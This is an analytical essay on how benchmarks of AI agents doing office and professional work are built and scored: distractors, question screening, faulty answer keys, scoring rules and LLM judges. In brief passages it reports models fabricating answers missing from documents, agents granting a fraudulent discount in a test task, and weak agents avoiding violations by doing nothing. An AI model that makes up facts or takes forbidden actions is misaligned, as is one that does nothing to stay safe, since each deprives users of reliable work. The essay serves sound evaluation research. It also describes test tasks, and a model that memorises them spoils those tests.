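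The average share of requirements met was much higher. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported averages of 56% for Fable 5 and 51% for Kimi K3. By early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with an Elo of 1811. Fable 5 had led in July with 1574, but Elo is a relative measure and the benchmark has since changed versions, so the gap does not show how much more of the work agents now get right.

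Artificial Analysis also identified the smallest set of files that an agent must read to satisfy each requirement. Models that met at least 30% of requirements overall passed about 55% of those that depended only on the prompt, and about 40% of those that depended on five or more files. This 15-point drop is an imperfect measure of the effect of clutter, because requirements that draw on more files probably also involve more reasoning, and the agent worked in the same crowded folders even when the prompt was enough. But these models failed about 45% of the requirements that depended only on the prompt, so much of the difficulty seems to have little to do with finding and reconciling documents.

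The kinds of error change as models improve. Less capable models most often overlook relevant files, submit unusable work or submit nothing. More capable models more often miss some requirements, including those hidden across the source files. Stronger models "fail more quietly", according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Wrong or unfinished analysis and formatting errors remain common at every level of capability.

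These are shares of each group's own errors, so strong models don't necessarily miss more requirements than weak ones. But the change affects what a low score means. A model that cannot produce a usable spreadsheet fails whether or not the Slack messages contradict one another. The contradictions matter more once models can do the basic work, so the benchmark may shift from measuring mainly execution to measuring mainly selection as models improve.

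### Old versions and conflicting records

*Workspace-Bench 1.0* simulates workspaces for five roles, such as logistics manager and backend developer, with 20,476 files in total. Its developers added redundant folders, ambiguous names and archive directories, and gave some files several versions with names like "report_v1", "report_reviewed" and "report_final". Of the 388 tasks, 136 require lineage tracing, or working out how files derive from one another and which version to use.

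For each task, annotators drew a graph of the essential files and the links between them. An average task has 4.7 files and 5.1 links. The graph helps to show whether an agent missed a document or read it but relied on the wrong one. A judging model uses the agent's log to reconstruct which files the agent used and how the agent connected them, then compares the result with the annotators' graph. Agents were much better at identifying the right files than at working out the relations between them. Lineage tracing was among most agents' weakest abilities.

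This is more direct evidence of trouble with selection than AutomationBench's pass rates, although the judging model may misread some logs. Trouble with selection does not fully explain the low scores, however, since some agents reconstructed the files and links well but still met relatively few requirements. The best combination of model and harness met nearly 60% of the requirements on a 100-task subset, and most of the errors were omissions or faulty reasoning.

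DAYJOB: Tax comes from Surge AI, which sells training data. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes 50 assignments with 1,789 files in total and a median of 30 per assignment. In one assignment, the distractor is the client's mistaken belief that a company that services silos operates only in Alabama. A log of the company's field crews shows work in five states, which may create tax obligations elsewhere.

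Other assignments are difficult without any misleading material. A client named Anna left her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date qualifies her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of the gain, because she will have lived there for at least two of the previous five years. Her eligibility would end around the end of August 2027. The model that Surge AI calls Astra mentioned this deadline in none of its five attempts, while Opus mentioned it in all five. A good adviser would probably mention it in case the sale was delayed, but an agent that omits it has not been misled by a distractor.

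Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best score on DAYJOB: Tax in October 2026, passing 10.8% of attempts. An attempt passed if it met at least 95% of the rubric. The assignments combine conflicting records with calculations and unrequested advice, so the score alone cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the records.

### When a distractor is fair

A distractor can be of a realistic kind and still be unfair in a particular task. It is fair if it meets four conditions:

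1. Material within the agent's reach settles the matter.
2. A competent professional would look there.
3. Such clutter occurs in real work at a similar rate.
4. Only one answer is defensible.

The fire drill task does well on most of these. The request mentions the spreadsheet of rules, so any careful employee would open it, and the rules leave only one valid email. The clutter may be too frequent to be realistic. Offices do send drafts and withdraw notices, but here four unread decoys arrive within 24 hours of the right message. The superseded notice is also newer than the email the agent should use, whereas a superseded notice is normally older than its replacement. An employee might well phone the facilities team to ask what had happened.

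The task with the clashing meetings has a less obvious trap. The request gives the time of the clash as 2 p.m. with no time zone, while the calendars use UTC. The right meetings start at 14:00 UTC. An agent that assumed the office was in New York would first look at 19:00 UTC and find a sales call. The call's description gives a different time, 2 p.m. Pacific (22:00 UTC). The trap is contrived, but there is no Zoom meeting at 19:00 UTC, so 14:00 UTC is the only defensible reading of the request.

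The Meridian task is harder to defend as published. The user says the company has closed the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal" and wants the agent to record the win and notify the right team. The expected answer uses the record for Meridian Corp. But people often shorten "Corporation" to "Corp", so the user could mean Meridian Corporation, and the agent has nobody to ask.

The exchange rates are also odd. The deal is worth €120,000, and the spreadsheet has a rate of 1.10 dollars per euro for 10 January and 1.30 for 25 January. Zapier expects the newer rate, which makes the deal worth $156,000. But an 18% rise in 15 days would be extraordinary for this currency pair, and a competent finance employee might suspect a typo.

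The routing policy then requires an extra notification "if the account has any open Critical/High escalations". The only such escalation in Zapier's description of the task belongs to Meridian's parent company, so someone who read the policy literally would send no extra notification and fail. The full task may contain rules that settle these questions. If it doesn't, a failure could result from a reasonable reading of the files.

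The silo assignment is a good example of a fair distractor because the crew log is in the files, a tax professional should check where a company works, and telling the client that only Alabama matters is hard to defend. How often clients make this mistake would have to be measured.

The developers of the four benchmarks document the conditions to different degrees:

| Benchmark | Material settles it | A professional would look there | Similar rate in real work | One defensible answer |
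|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Runs with hint sheets | Prompts mention policy documents | Customer workflows, but synthetic distractors | Audits of samples |
| AA-Briefcase | Smallest set of files for each requirement | Experts drew on their own work | Experts' experience | Rubrics with fixed requirements |
| Workspace-Bench | Graph of essential files | Experts using AI tools met 80.7% of requirements | Staff questionnaire and expert review of the folders | Experts cross-checked the reference answers |
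| DAYJOB: Tax | Expert review for solvability | Tax experts wrote the tasks | Real professional workflows as the starting point | Expert review for correctness |

The evidence for AutomationBench is strongest on the first condition, because the runs with hints show that an agent can reach the required final state and pass the checks. They don't show that a professional without hints would look in the right places, or that no other outcome would be reasonable. Shepard and Salimans acknowledge that there were too many tasks to review them all by hand in a reasonable time, and that synthetic tasks may be unrealistic or impossible.

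Across the four benchmarks, the rate of clutter has the weakest support. An expert can confirm that duplicate records exist without knowing whether they affect one customer in ten or one in a thousand. Zapier is unusually well placed to measure this rate, since Clifton reports that the company handles more than 2 billion tasks a month for 3.7 million companies, but the AutomationBench paper doesn't report it. Counting near-identical names and outdated rows in a sample of consenting customers' databases would better support the claim of realism than another round of harder tasks.

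### When a distractor is also correct

Adding a distractor can create a second right answer, as happened with MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of the widely used multiple-choice exam MMLU. Its developers used a language model to write additional wrong options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check questions from both versions against 19 rules that educators use for writing exams. Ten models averaged 79% on the sampled MMLU questions and 63% on the MMLU-Pro questions. But the share of questions flagged for having a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro.

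In one question, the model must work out how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer is "zero", but one of the added distractors is "does not change", which is also correct. A model that solves the problem can therefore still choose an option that is marked wrong.

The percentages are estimates, because the best single judging model agreed with human annotators on only 82% of such rulings. The faulty distractors also don't account for the whole drop in accuracy, since MMLU-Pro has more options per question, which makes guessing harder. The comparison still shows that a drop in scores after adding distractors is weak evidence that the test has improved.

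This mistake is even easier to make in a simulated office, where the right answer depends on how records relate to one another. Suppose a task designer adds a recent record to the renewal task for a company called Northgate Dental Group, with its own purchasing contact, and intends it as an unrelated business. A careful agent might infer that the dental practice has joined the group and that the group now does its purchasing. Unless something in the files rules this out, sending the quote to the group is defensible. Stronger models may also be more likely to notice the possible connection, so the decoy could penalise them.

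Balepur and colleagues argue that if coping with noise is part of what a benchmark measures, its developers should add the noise systematically and know which questions contain it, ideally in a separate task. They are replying to some researchers who defend flawed questions by saying that real users write badly too. AutomationBench's published examples partly meet the standard Balepur and colleagues propose, because they list the decoys, but the benchmark's developers report only one combined score for handling clutter, following policies and finding endpoints.

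Sometimes there may be no fair way to make a test harder. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a benchmark of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, on which the best models scored 98%. The company reviewed a range of ways to make the tasks harder and found none that produced fair tasks and still separated the top models on their use of the browser. It published these findings instead of the benchmark.

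## Choosing questions because models fail them

A developer can make a test harder without adding anything to the tasks by writing many candidate questions, running current models on them and keeping only those that the models get wrong. The best-known result of this method, called selection by failure, is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Its organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that an AI could answer. The University of Sydney (2026) points out that this explains the low scores at its release. For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), each student on the project proposed five questions that looked easy for people but that frontier models (the most capable ones at the time) got wrong.

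### GDP.pdf's two-failure rule

Surge AI selected questions that models failed when it built GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 questions about professional documents. The questions are split evenly across ten fields: finance, healthcare, law, scientific research, engineering, construction, manufacturing, insurance, real estate and human resources. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports that people working in these fields submitted questions from their own jobs, each with the original PDF, a note on why the task mattered and a first version of the answer.

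Several frontier models then attempted each question. A question advanced only if at least two of them failed in a major way, by giving a materially wrong answer, leaving out a decisive piece of evidence or fabricating a claim. Differences in phrasing did not count.

Surge AI next rejected questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, that relied on context only the contributor had, or that were too ambiguous. Doing this after the models' attempts makes sense because two models are more likely to fail an ambiguous question than a clear one. The expert then wrote a rubric of yes/no requirements. As a final check, the reference answer had to meet every requirement, and a deliberately bad answer had to fail the one the question was built around.

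Many of these documents contain naturally occurring distractors. For one question, the model has to decide whether three comparable sales marked "PENDING" would change a property's estimated value. They would not, because the label is in the column for registration dates and the estimate already includes the sale prices. Every model in the first round of testing treated the label as a reason to doubt the prices. In another task, the model has to list the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, and a footnote changes one company's date enough to remove it from the list. Most models ignored the footnote.

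The most common error was reading the wrong cell of a table. Models also misread charts, miscounted symbols on floor plans, and quoted sections of deeds that a later amendment had replaced. They sometimes answered from general knowledge instead of the document. When asked about drilling a particular titanium alloy, for example, every model recommended a type of drill bit that the attached manual advises against. Some questions have no answer in the PDF, and most models made one up. These patterns are useful to developers, but they come from questions that two models had already failed, so they don't show how often a model misreads a table in ordinary use.

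A model's score is its all-pass rate, averaged over five runs. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led 17 models with 30.7%, and the weakest three scored 2%. GPT-6.1 Sol now leads Surge AI's *GDP.pdf Leaderboard* with 35%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 34.2% and Muse Wonder Full with 33.2%. Gemini 4 Neon leads Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* with 33.4%, in a separate run with its own setup.

The screening rule required failures that matter, but in scoring, an answer fails if it misses any requirement. In an example shown by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.5 Flash was asked which subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective-tissue disorders, are associated with mutations in a certain gene. Its answer met 10 of the 11 requirements but failed because it listed a related syndrome among the subtypes. A doctor would have to judge whether this is a major failure. In earlier results from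 Surge AI, GPT-5.5 passed 25% of tasks outright but met 76.76% of the requirements on average, so many of its failed answers must have been largely correct.

Surge AI contrasts GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 30.7% with its 94.6% on the hardest part of GPQA, a science exam. Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits when a benchmark shows that models still have much to learn. The gap between the scores is partly due to the screening, which selected questions that models fail. Garre and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that the pass rates measure performance on "adversarially selected professional tasks" and not on professional document work in general.

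### What the screen does to a score

In a hypothetical example of how large this effect can be, an author writes 1,000 candidate questions. Model A always passes 500, always fails 300, and passes each of the other 200 half the time, so it averages 60% on the whole pool. The author runs A once and keeps the questions it fails.

| Model A's performance | Candidates | Kept after one run | Expected passes on a second run |
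|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes half the time | 200 | About 100 | About 50 |
| Always fails | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | About 400 | About 50 |

On the new benchmark, A passes about 50 of 400 questions, or 12.5%, although it is as capable as it was when it scored 60%. It scores above zero only because about 100 of its original failures were due to bad luck.

Model B also scores 60% on the pool, but its weaknesses are unrelated to A's. The screen removes about the same share of the questions B finds easy as of those it finds hard, so B still scores about 60% on the benchmark. B therefore looks far better than A on the benchmark, although the two models are equally good.

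Requiring two failures does not remove the problem. If A and B must both fail a question, about 160 candidates remain, and each model scores about 12.5% on them. But GDP.pdf requires two failures among several models, a rule that becomes more lenient as the number of models grows. With five models like A that have unrelated weaknesses, about 663 of the 1,000 candidates would have at least two failures, and each model would score about 50% on them.

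Garre and colleagues argue that using a pool of models keeps the selection from depending on any single model's weaknesses. This is an advantage, but they don't name the models or say how many candidate questions the screen eliminated, so nobody outside Surge AI can estimate how much the screen lowered the scores.

GPT-6.1 Sol is too new to have been one of the screening models, so its score of 35% is more informative than an older model's. If its weaknesses were unrelated to those of the screening models, it would also score about 35% on the unscreened questions. It probably shares many of their weaknesses and would therefore score higher on the unscreened questions, but without those questions there is no way to tell whether the difference is five points or 40.

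Screening also raises the share of questions for which the author wrote the wrong answer key. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 candidates have wrong keys. A model that answers them correctly is marked wrong, so all 30 survive A's screen, and their share rises from 3% of the pool to 7.5% of the benchmark. If both A and B have to fail, only about 141 sound questions remain, and the 30 make up about 17.5% of the benchmark. Adding a second model protects against one model's peculiar weaknesses, but it makes this problem worse because every competent model fails a question with a wrong key.

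### A strict screen and a lenient one

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests factual questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. Researchers in language processing wrote the questions and revised them until several models failed repeatedly. The hardest set, Seal-0, contains the 111 questions that no tested model answered correctly in 10 to 15 attempts. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the smaller version of each, and Llama 4 Scout, tested both with and without web browsing. At least two graduate-level reviewers and an expert checked each question.

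GPT-4.1's score of 0% on Seal-0 therefore results from the selection rule. GPT-5, released later, scored 43.2% with search. Pham and colleagues also published Seal-Hard, a larger set that adds 143 difficult questions that missed the threshold, so outsiders can see part of the candidate pool. Their percentages imply that GPT-4.1 with search answered about 36% of the added questions correctly.

The same calculation for GPT-5 gives about 80% on the additional questions, nearly twice its score on Seal-0. GPT-5 was not used to select the questions, so Seal-0 seems to be harder for models other than the five used in screening too. However, GPT-5 comes from the same company as four of those five models and may share their weaknesses. Wrong answer keys concentrated in Seal-0 would also lower its score there.

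Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has a much more lenient screen. It consists of questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each starting question had to get at least one wrong answer when five named models attempted it four times each. It also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a frontier model to get wrong. The final benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one starting question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

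A question needs only one error in 20 answers to be selected, so one that all five models answered correctly 97% of the time would still have about a 46% chance of selection. It therefore isn't surprising that the best five of the 18 models in the evaluation scored 96% to 98% on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

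Kelly and colleagues use these results to argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling (the hardest problems it can solve) but hide its floor (the simple things it can do every time). A model that solves a problem once in four tries can solve it, but a company that wants to automate the task needs it to succeed on every try. Across the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

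The argument doesn't depend much on the screening, because the drop from about 97% to 86% occurs within the same set of questions. The absolute figures do, since questions that no model had ever missed would presumably give higher scores on both measures. Only the starting questions had to produce an error, so comparing them with their variants would roughly show how much the screening affects scores.

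Garre and colleagues also describe GDP.pdf as a test of the floor, but their score supports this less well because it averages five runs instead of counting the tasks that a model passes every time. The questions were also chosen because other models had failed them, so a model could be very reliable on ordinary leases and benefits packets and still score 35%.

### Real weaknesses and wrong answer keys

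The best defence of choosing questions because models fail them is that it finds real errors. A model that quotes a superseded section of a deed has made a mistake, even if the benchmark excludes many easier questions. Developers learn more about what to fix from 100 failures than from 1,000 questions that their model mostly answers correctly.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) treats failures shared by many models as stronger evidence of a common limitation than errors concentrated in one model. It reports that eight models attempted 2,876 questions about images three times each, and that none of them ever solved 461 (16%). Treating these failures as evidence of a common limitation is reasonable if the answer keys are right, but one would expect most of the wrong keys to be among the unsolved questions.

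Selection can also remove questions that models answer correctly for the wrong reasons. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) presents AFLite, an algorithm that repeatedly discards examples whose labels simple classifiers can predict. Models trained on the remaining examples did better on test sets that differed from the training data, which suggests that models can learn misleading shortcuts from some of the discarded examples.

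Another advantage is that these benchmarks take longer to saturate. The best GDP.pdf score on Surge AI's leaderboard has risen by only about four points since July. But progress would also be slow if faulty questions limited the score.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the method by filtering four existing benchmarks with AFLite, using 18 different models as the filter. Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for all models, including those that had no part in the filtering. On one benchmark, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter.

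The rankings were less dependable, because they changed with the choice of filter. Models built on the same base as the filtering model did especially badly. The filter also kept a disproportionate share of examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison between models depended on the most contentious cases. The models were far weaker than today's, and the tasks had only a few possible answers, so these effects may differ in size in office work.

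*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on faulty questions. Physicists reviewed questions from six physics benchmarks and attributed the apparent errors to the model, the grader or the benchmark's authors. For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt.

In the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, 148 of 152 such cases came from faults in the question, the answer key or the grader. One grader gave no credit for a correct formula for the tension in a rope because the model had written it in a different but equivalent form. Most of the errors in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam also came from faults in the benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score there rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after corrections.

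This audit also has a selection effect, because checking only a model's failures cannot reveal a wrong answer key that happens to match the model's wrong answer. The corrected Humanity's Last Exam physics set also has 116 questions instead of 202. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 86 of the missing questions, dropping them would by itself raise its score to about 82%. The corrected score therefore depends heavily on whether the reviewers removed the right questions.

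Still, scores also rose for models whose failures did not guide the audit. Claude Fable 5 gained 28.6 points on this set and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.9, compared with 31.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gains this large for all three are hard to explain unless many of the questions were faulty. The physics results show that faulty questions can make scores on an expert-written test far too low. They don't show that GDP.pdf has the same problem, since its experts checked for ambiguity after the screening.

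### Publishing the pool and rechecking the answers

Benchmark authors can show how screening affects scores by publishing the rejected questions and naming the screening models. Readers could then compare a model's score on the benchmark with its score on the whole pool. Authors who must keep the questions private would still help readers by reporting both scores. Kelly et al. and Pham et al. name their screening models, so readers at least know which models' results to discount.

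The main comparison should use models that were not used in the screening, preferably from several developers. Rerunning a screening model does not solve the problem, as model A's 12.5% shows. Screening with a varied set of models also helps. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the model behind the assistant Alice AI, describes medical and legal benchmarks built from errors by several in-house models, experimental versions and other companies' models, partly to avoid targeting one model's weaknesses.

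The same report describes a good check on the answer keys. A second expert answers every question without seeing the author's answer, and a third reviews any disagreement and corrects the question or the key where needed. This is a stronger test than asking a reviewer whether an existing answer looks right, because a reviewer who has seen a plausible wrong answer can be persuaded by it. In the renewal task, the second expert would have to work out which Northgate record was current without seeing the key.

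Such checks are especially important when organisers pay people to find failures, because a question with a subtle mistake in its answer key will also make models appear to fail. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google launched its benchmark alongside a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that frontier models still fail.

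Rechecking every question is expensive, so researchers at Stanford developed a way to decide which ones to check first. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start with a table of which models answered which questions correctly. They assume that a model's average score captures everything the benchmark reveals about its ability. This assumption leads to the Rasch model, a standard formula in exam statistics. It gives the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty z correctly:

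P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

The probability of a correct answer rises with ability on every question, so success on one question should correlate positively with the total score and with success on the other questions. A question that strong models tend to fail and weak models tend to pass may have a wrong answer key, as may an exam question whose distractors attract the best students. Truong and colleagues calculate three statistics to check for these correlations, flag the questions with the most suspicious values and send them to experts for review. A language model can do a first review to save the experts time.

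In the benchmark where the method worked best, out of nine tested, experts confirmed evident flaws in 84% of the questions it flagged. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in which earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, the method's statistics found faulty questions faster than simpler methods did, although no single statistic found them all. Corrections can change a ranking considerably. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from last to second on GSM8K after revision. Some faults are trivial to fix. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) mentions a grader that expected "$5" and rejected "$5.00".

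The method has two weaknesses when applied to tests with many distractors. If every model fails a question, the scores on it don't vary, so the correlations cannot distinguish a hard question from a broken one. A strict screen produces many questions that every model fails, at least until better models arrive. The method also assumes that a test measures a single ability, whereas the renewal task combines execution, selection and refusal. If the models best at producing quotes were also the most willing to grant the fraudulent 40% discount, a sound test of refusal could look faulty. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark measuring several abilities can produce negative correlations even when its questions have no faults.

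Experts outside the company can already recheck GDP.pdf, because Surge AI has published all 100 questions with their documents and rubrics. Publishing them also makes it easier for developers to train on them. For its spreadsheet benchmark, *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), Surge AI released only three of the 70 tasks and held out the other 67. Outside experts can't look for errors in the answer keys to those 67 unless Surge AI gives them access.

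## Scoring tasks with many requirements

An evaluator grading the renewal task gives a verdict on each requirement in the rubric, then combines the verdicts into a score. Even with a sound answer key, the rule for combining them can change which of two agents scores higher.

### What each score tells someone who delegates

Suppose three agents fail the renewal task. The first sends correct quotes to Northgate and one other customer but forgets the third customer. The second sends all three quotes but grants Northgate the fraudulent 40% discount. The third sends nothing. The table applies four scoring rules to the original five requirements. The weighted rule gives half the weight to the requirement that nobody receives a 40% offer and splits the rest equally among the other four. The guardrail rule gives partial credit for those four requirements, but no credit if the agent makes a 40% offer.

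| Mistake | All-pass | Share of requirements met | Weighted share | Guardrail rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets one customer | Fail | 80% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Grants the 40% discount | Fail | 60% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Sends nothing | Fail | 20% | 50% | 0% |

An all-pass rate estimates how often the work needs no correction, which a manager needs to know before letting quotes go out unchecked. But all three agents get the same score on it, even though the manager would prefer the first. The mean criterion-pass rate suits someone who will review the work anyway, since it shows roughly how much is already right, but it doesn't show how long the reviewer will need to find the rest. The usefulness of a weighted share depends on its weights. Here the agent that sends nothing scores higher than the one that grants the discount. That ranking is defensible, but a score of 50% for sending nothing doesn't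 mean that half of the job is done.

The same benchmark can look easy or hard depending on whether it is scored by the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion (the all-pass rate) or by the share of all criteria it meets. The highest all-pass rate on Surge AI's GDP.pdf leaderboard is 35%, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model met 83.4% of the criteria without tools.

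The evaluator also has to decide how to obtain the verdicts. Zapier uses a program, not a model judge, to inspect the final state of the applications. Such a check can show whether the records ended up right, but not whether an email was tactful, or whether the agent read confidential files along the way, unless doing so left a trace in the records.

For reports and presentations, a judge can instead compare two agents' work and pick the better one. An Elo rating summarises many such comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, an agent rated d points above another should win with probability

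P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In AA-Briefcase, for example, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1609 points and its predecessor 1483. If the usual scale applies, the 126-point gap means Carbon's work should beat its predecessor's about 67% of the time, but both agents' work could still be unusable. Part of Carbon's gain came from better presentation. Its rating rose by 293 points for presentation and by 120 for the quality of its analysis, but a client who relies on the figures in the work would care more about the analysis.

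Comparisons are more informative when one side is a known standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good, so it can be interpreted even if only one agent is tested.

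### How requirements multiply

If an agent handles each of n traps correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it passes the task with probability pⁿ. At 90% per trap, the agent passes 59% of tasks with five traps and 35% of tasks with ten. To pass half of the tasks with ten traps, it would need to handle each trap correctly 93.3% of the time. With 56 requirements, it would need 98.8%.

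Real errors may not be independent, and the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) from Harvey, a company that builds AI agents for lawyers, provides a way to check. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, with over 75,000 criteria written by experts. Each task has a short instruction, like one a partner might give an associate, and a closed set of documents that mixes important files with peripheral ones. In one task, the agent must review the contracts of a fictional software company that is about to be sold for $458 million, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

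Anthropic ran Opus 5 five times on 1,235 of the tasks. The model met 93.74% of the criteria on average but passed only 23.58% of the tasks. If it met each criterion independently with that average probability, it would pass about 2.7% of tasks with 56 criteria, the median number. The actual pass rate is almost nine times as high, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

This estimate treats every task as if it had the median number of criteria, but the number ranges from 23 to 194, and tasks with fewer criteria are easier to pass. Anthropic doesn't give the full distribution, but its figures are enough to calculate an upper limit. At least half of the tasks have 56 or more criteria, so their pass rate would be at most 2.7% if the criteria were independent. If all the other tasks had only 23, their pass rate would be 22.6%. The overall rate would then be at most about 13%,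 still well below 23.58%.

Differences in difficulty among a task's criteria also can't explain the gap, because for a given average pass rate they make a perfect result less likely. If a model meets each of two independent criteria 90% of the time, it meets both in 81% of runs. If it always meets one and meets the other 80% of the time, it meets both in only 80% of runs.

Harvey's way of writing rubrics is one likely reason for the clustering. The ownership task has 57 criteria but only nine planted legal issues. Each issue has four to nine criteria covering the facts, severity, financial exposure and recommended action, so an agent that overlooks an issue will fail several criteria at once. If all the criteria for an issue always passed or failed together, and each of nine issues had a 93.74% chance of success, the agent would pass about 56% of such tasks. The actual rate lies between this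 figure and the 2.7% expected for 56 separate criteria, and is consistent with about 22 independent requirements per task.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, which would produce clustering even without linked criteria. The system card's Toolathlon result suggests how strong this effect can be. Toolathlon has 108 office and research tasks that require many software tools, and Opus 5 passed 80.6% of single attempts. If it were equally likely to pass every task, it would pass about 52% of tasks on all three of three attempts. It passed 73.1% of them all three times, so it passes many tasks reliably and fails others repeatedly.

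The LAB averages can't separate these two explanations. That would require results for each criterion in each task, which would also show whether the missed issues were the ones hidden among peripheral files. The share of criteria met also doesn't determine the share of tasks passed. On Harvey's held-out tasks, Opus 5 met a similar 94.1% of the criteria but passed only 11.7% of the tasks.

### Harder criteria and forbidden actions

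Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark has 200 tasks that require agents to turn visual material such as floor plans, scans and maps into reports, spreadsheets or presentations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), each rubric has about 70 weighted criteria of two types. "Regression" criteria, a name borrowed from software testing, are baseline checks that models should pass. "Climb" criteria are harder and are meant to separate strong models. The headline score is the weighted share of Climb criteria that an agent meets.

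Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54%. In Google's own runs, they score 73.3% and 71.9% on the full rubric, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo adds that the rubrics weight factual accuracy at 75% and visual design at 25%, and that Google regards the top three models as statistically tied on its headline measure.

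Leaving out the easy criteria lowers scores, so the benchmark will take longer to saturate. But someone who wants to delegate work needs the baseline results at least as much as the Climb score. An architect can plan around an agent that misses a subtle conflict between two drawings, because architects check for such conflicts anyway. An agent that sometimes gets the number of floors wrong is harder to use, and a Climb score of 57% doesn't show how often that happens.

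AutomationBench-AA is the version of Zapier's benchmark that gives no credit for a task if the agent does something forbidden. It has nearly 12,000 checks, or about 18 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). Some checks are objectives the agent must achieve, and the others are guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break.

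Penalties pull scores well below completion rates. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of objectives but scored 48.6%. Gemini 4 Neon, which now leads Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, completes about 94% and scores 79.3%. The better agents now leave little work undone, so they lose most of their remaining points for forbidden actions.

The distinction makes sense for delegated work. If an agent forgets a renewal quote, a colleague can send it the next day, but nobody can unsend an offer of 40% off. The rule is crude in other respects, because the penalty is the same for a message in the wrong Slack channel as for an unauthorised discount, and the same for one violation as for five.

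Counting violations alone would be worse, because every guardrail holds at the start and an agent can avoid violations by doing nothing. Several weak models, including the small open model Gemma 3 12B, average 0.00 violations per task. Refusal tests have the same problem, since an agent that ignores its mailbox will never grant the fraudulent discount. Evaluators should therefore count a refusal as a success only if the agent also does the legitimate work.

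### When a model is the judge

Legal memos have no final state that a program can check, so LAB uses a language model to judge whether a deliverable meets each criterion. An all-pass score is very sensitive to this judge's errors. Suppose a deliverable meets all 56 of its criteria, but the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. If these errors are independent, the deliverable passes only 57% of the time, and with a 2% error rate it passes 32% of the time. The mean criterion-pass rate would fall by only one or two points.

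*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges make such errors on 2,458 cases. Each case has an agent's research report or the log of a coding task, one criterion, and a verdict from human annotators. The paper scores judges by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the work meets and on criteria that it doesn't. Raw accuracy can mislead because, on work that meets 94% of its criteria, a judge that approves everything is right 94% of the time, though its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

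The best judge reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding logs, about the same as the human annotators' 94.5% and 90.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge in Anthropic's LAB run, reached 89.4% and 83.0%. On LAB it rejected only about 6% of Opus 5's criteria, so it can't have been very strict. If its balanced accuracy there was also around 89%, it must have approved roughly 15% to 21% of the criteria the model failed, and a memo with one real omission would pass about one time in six.

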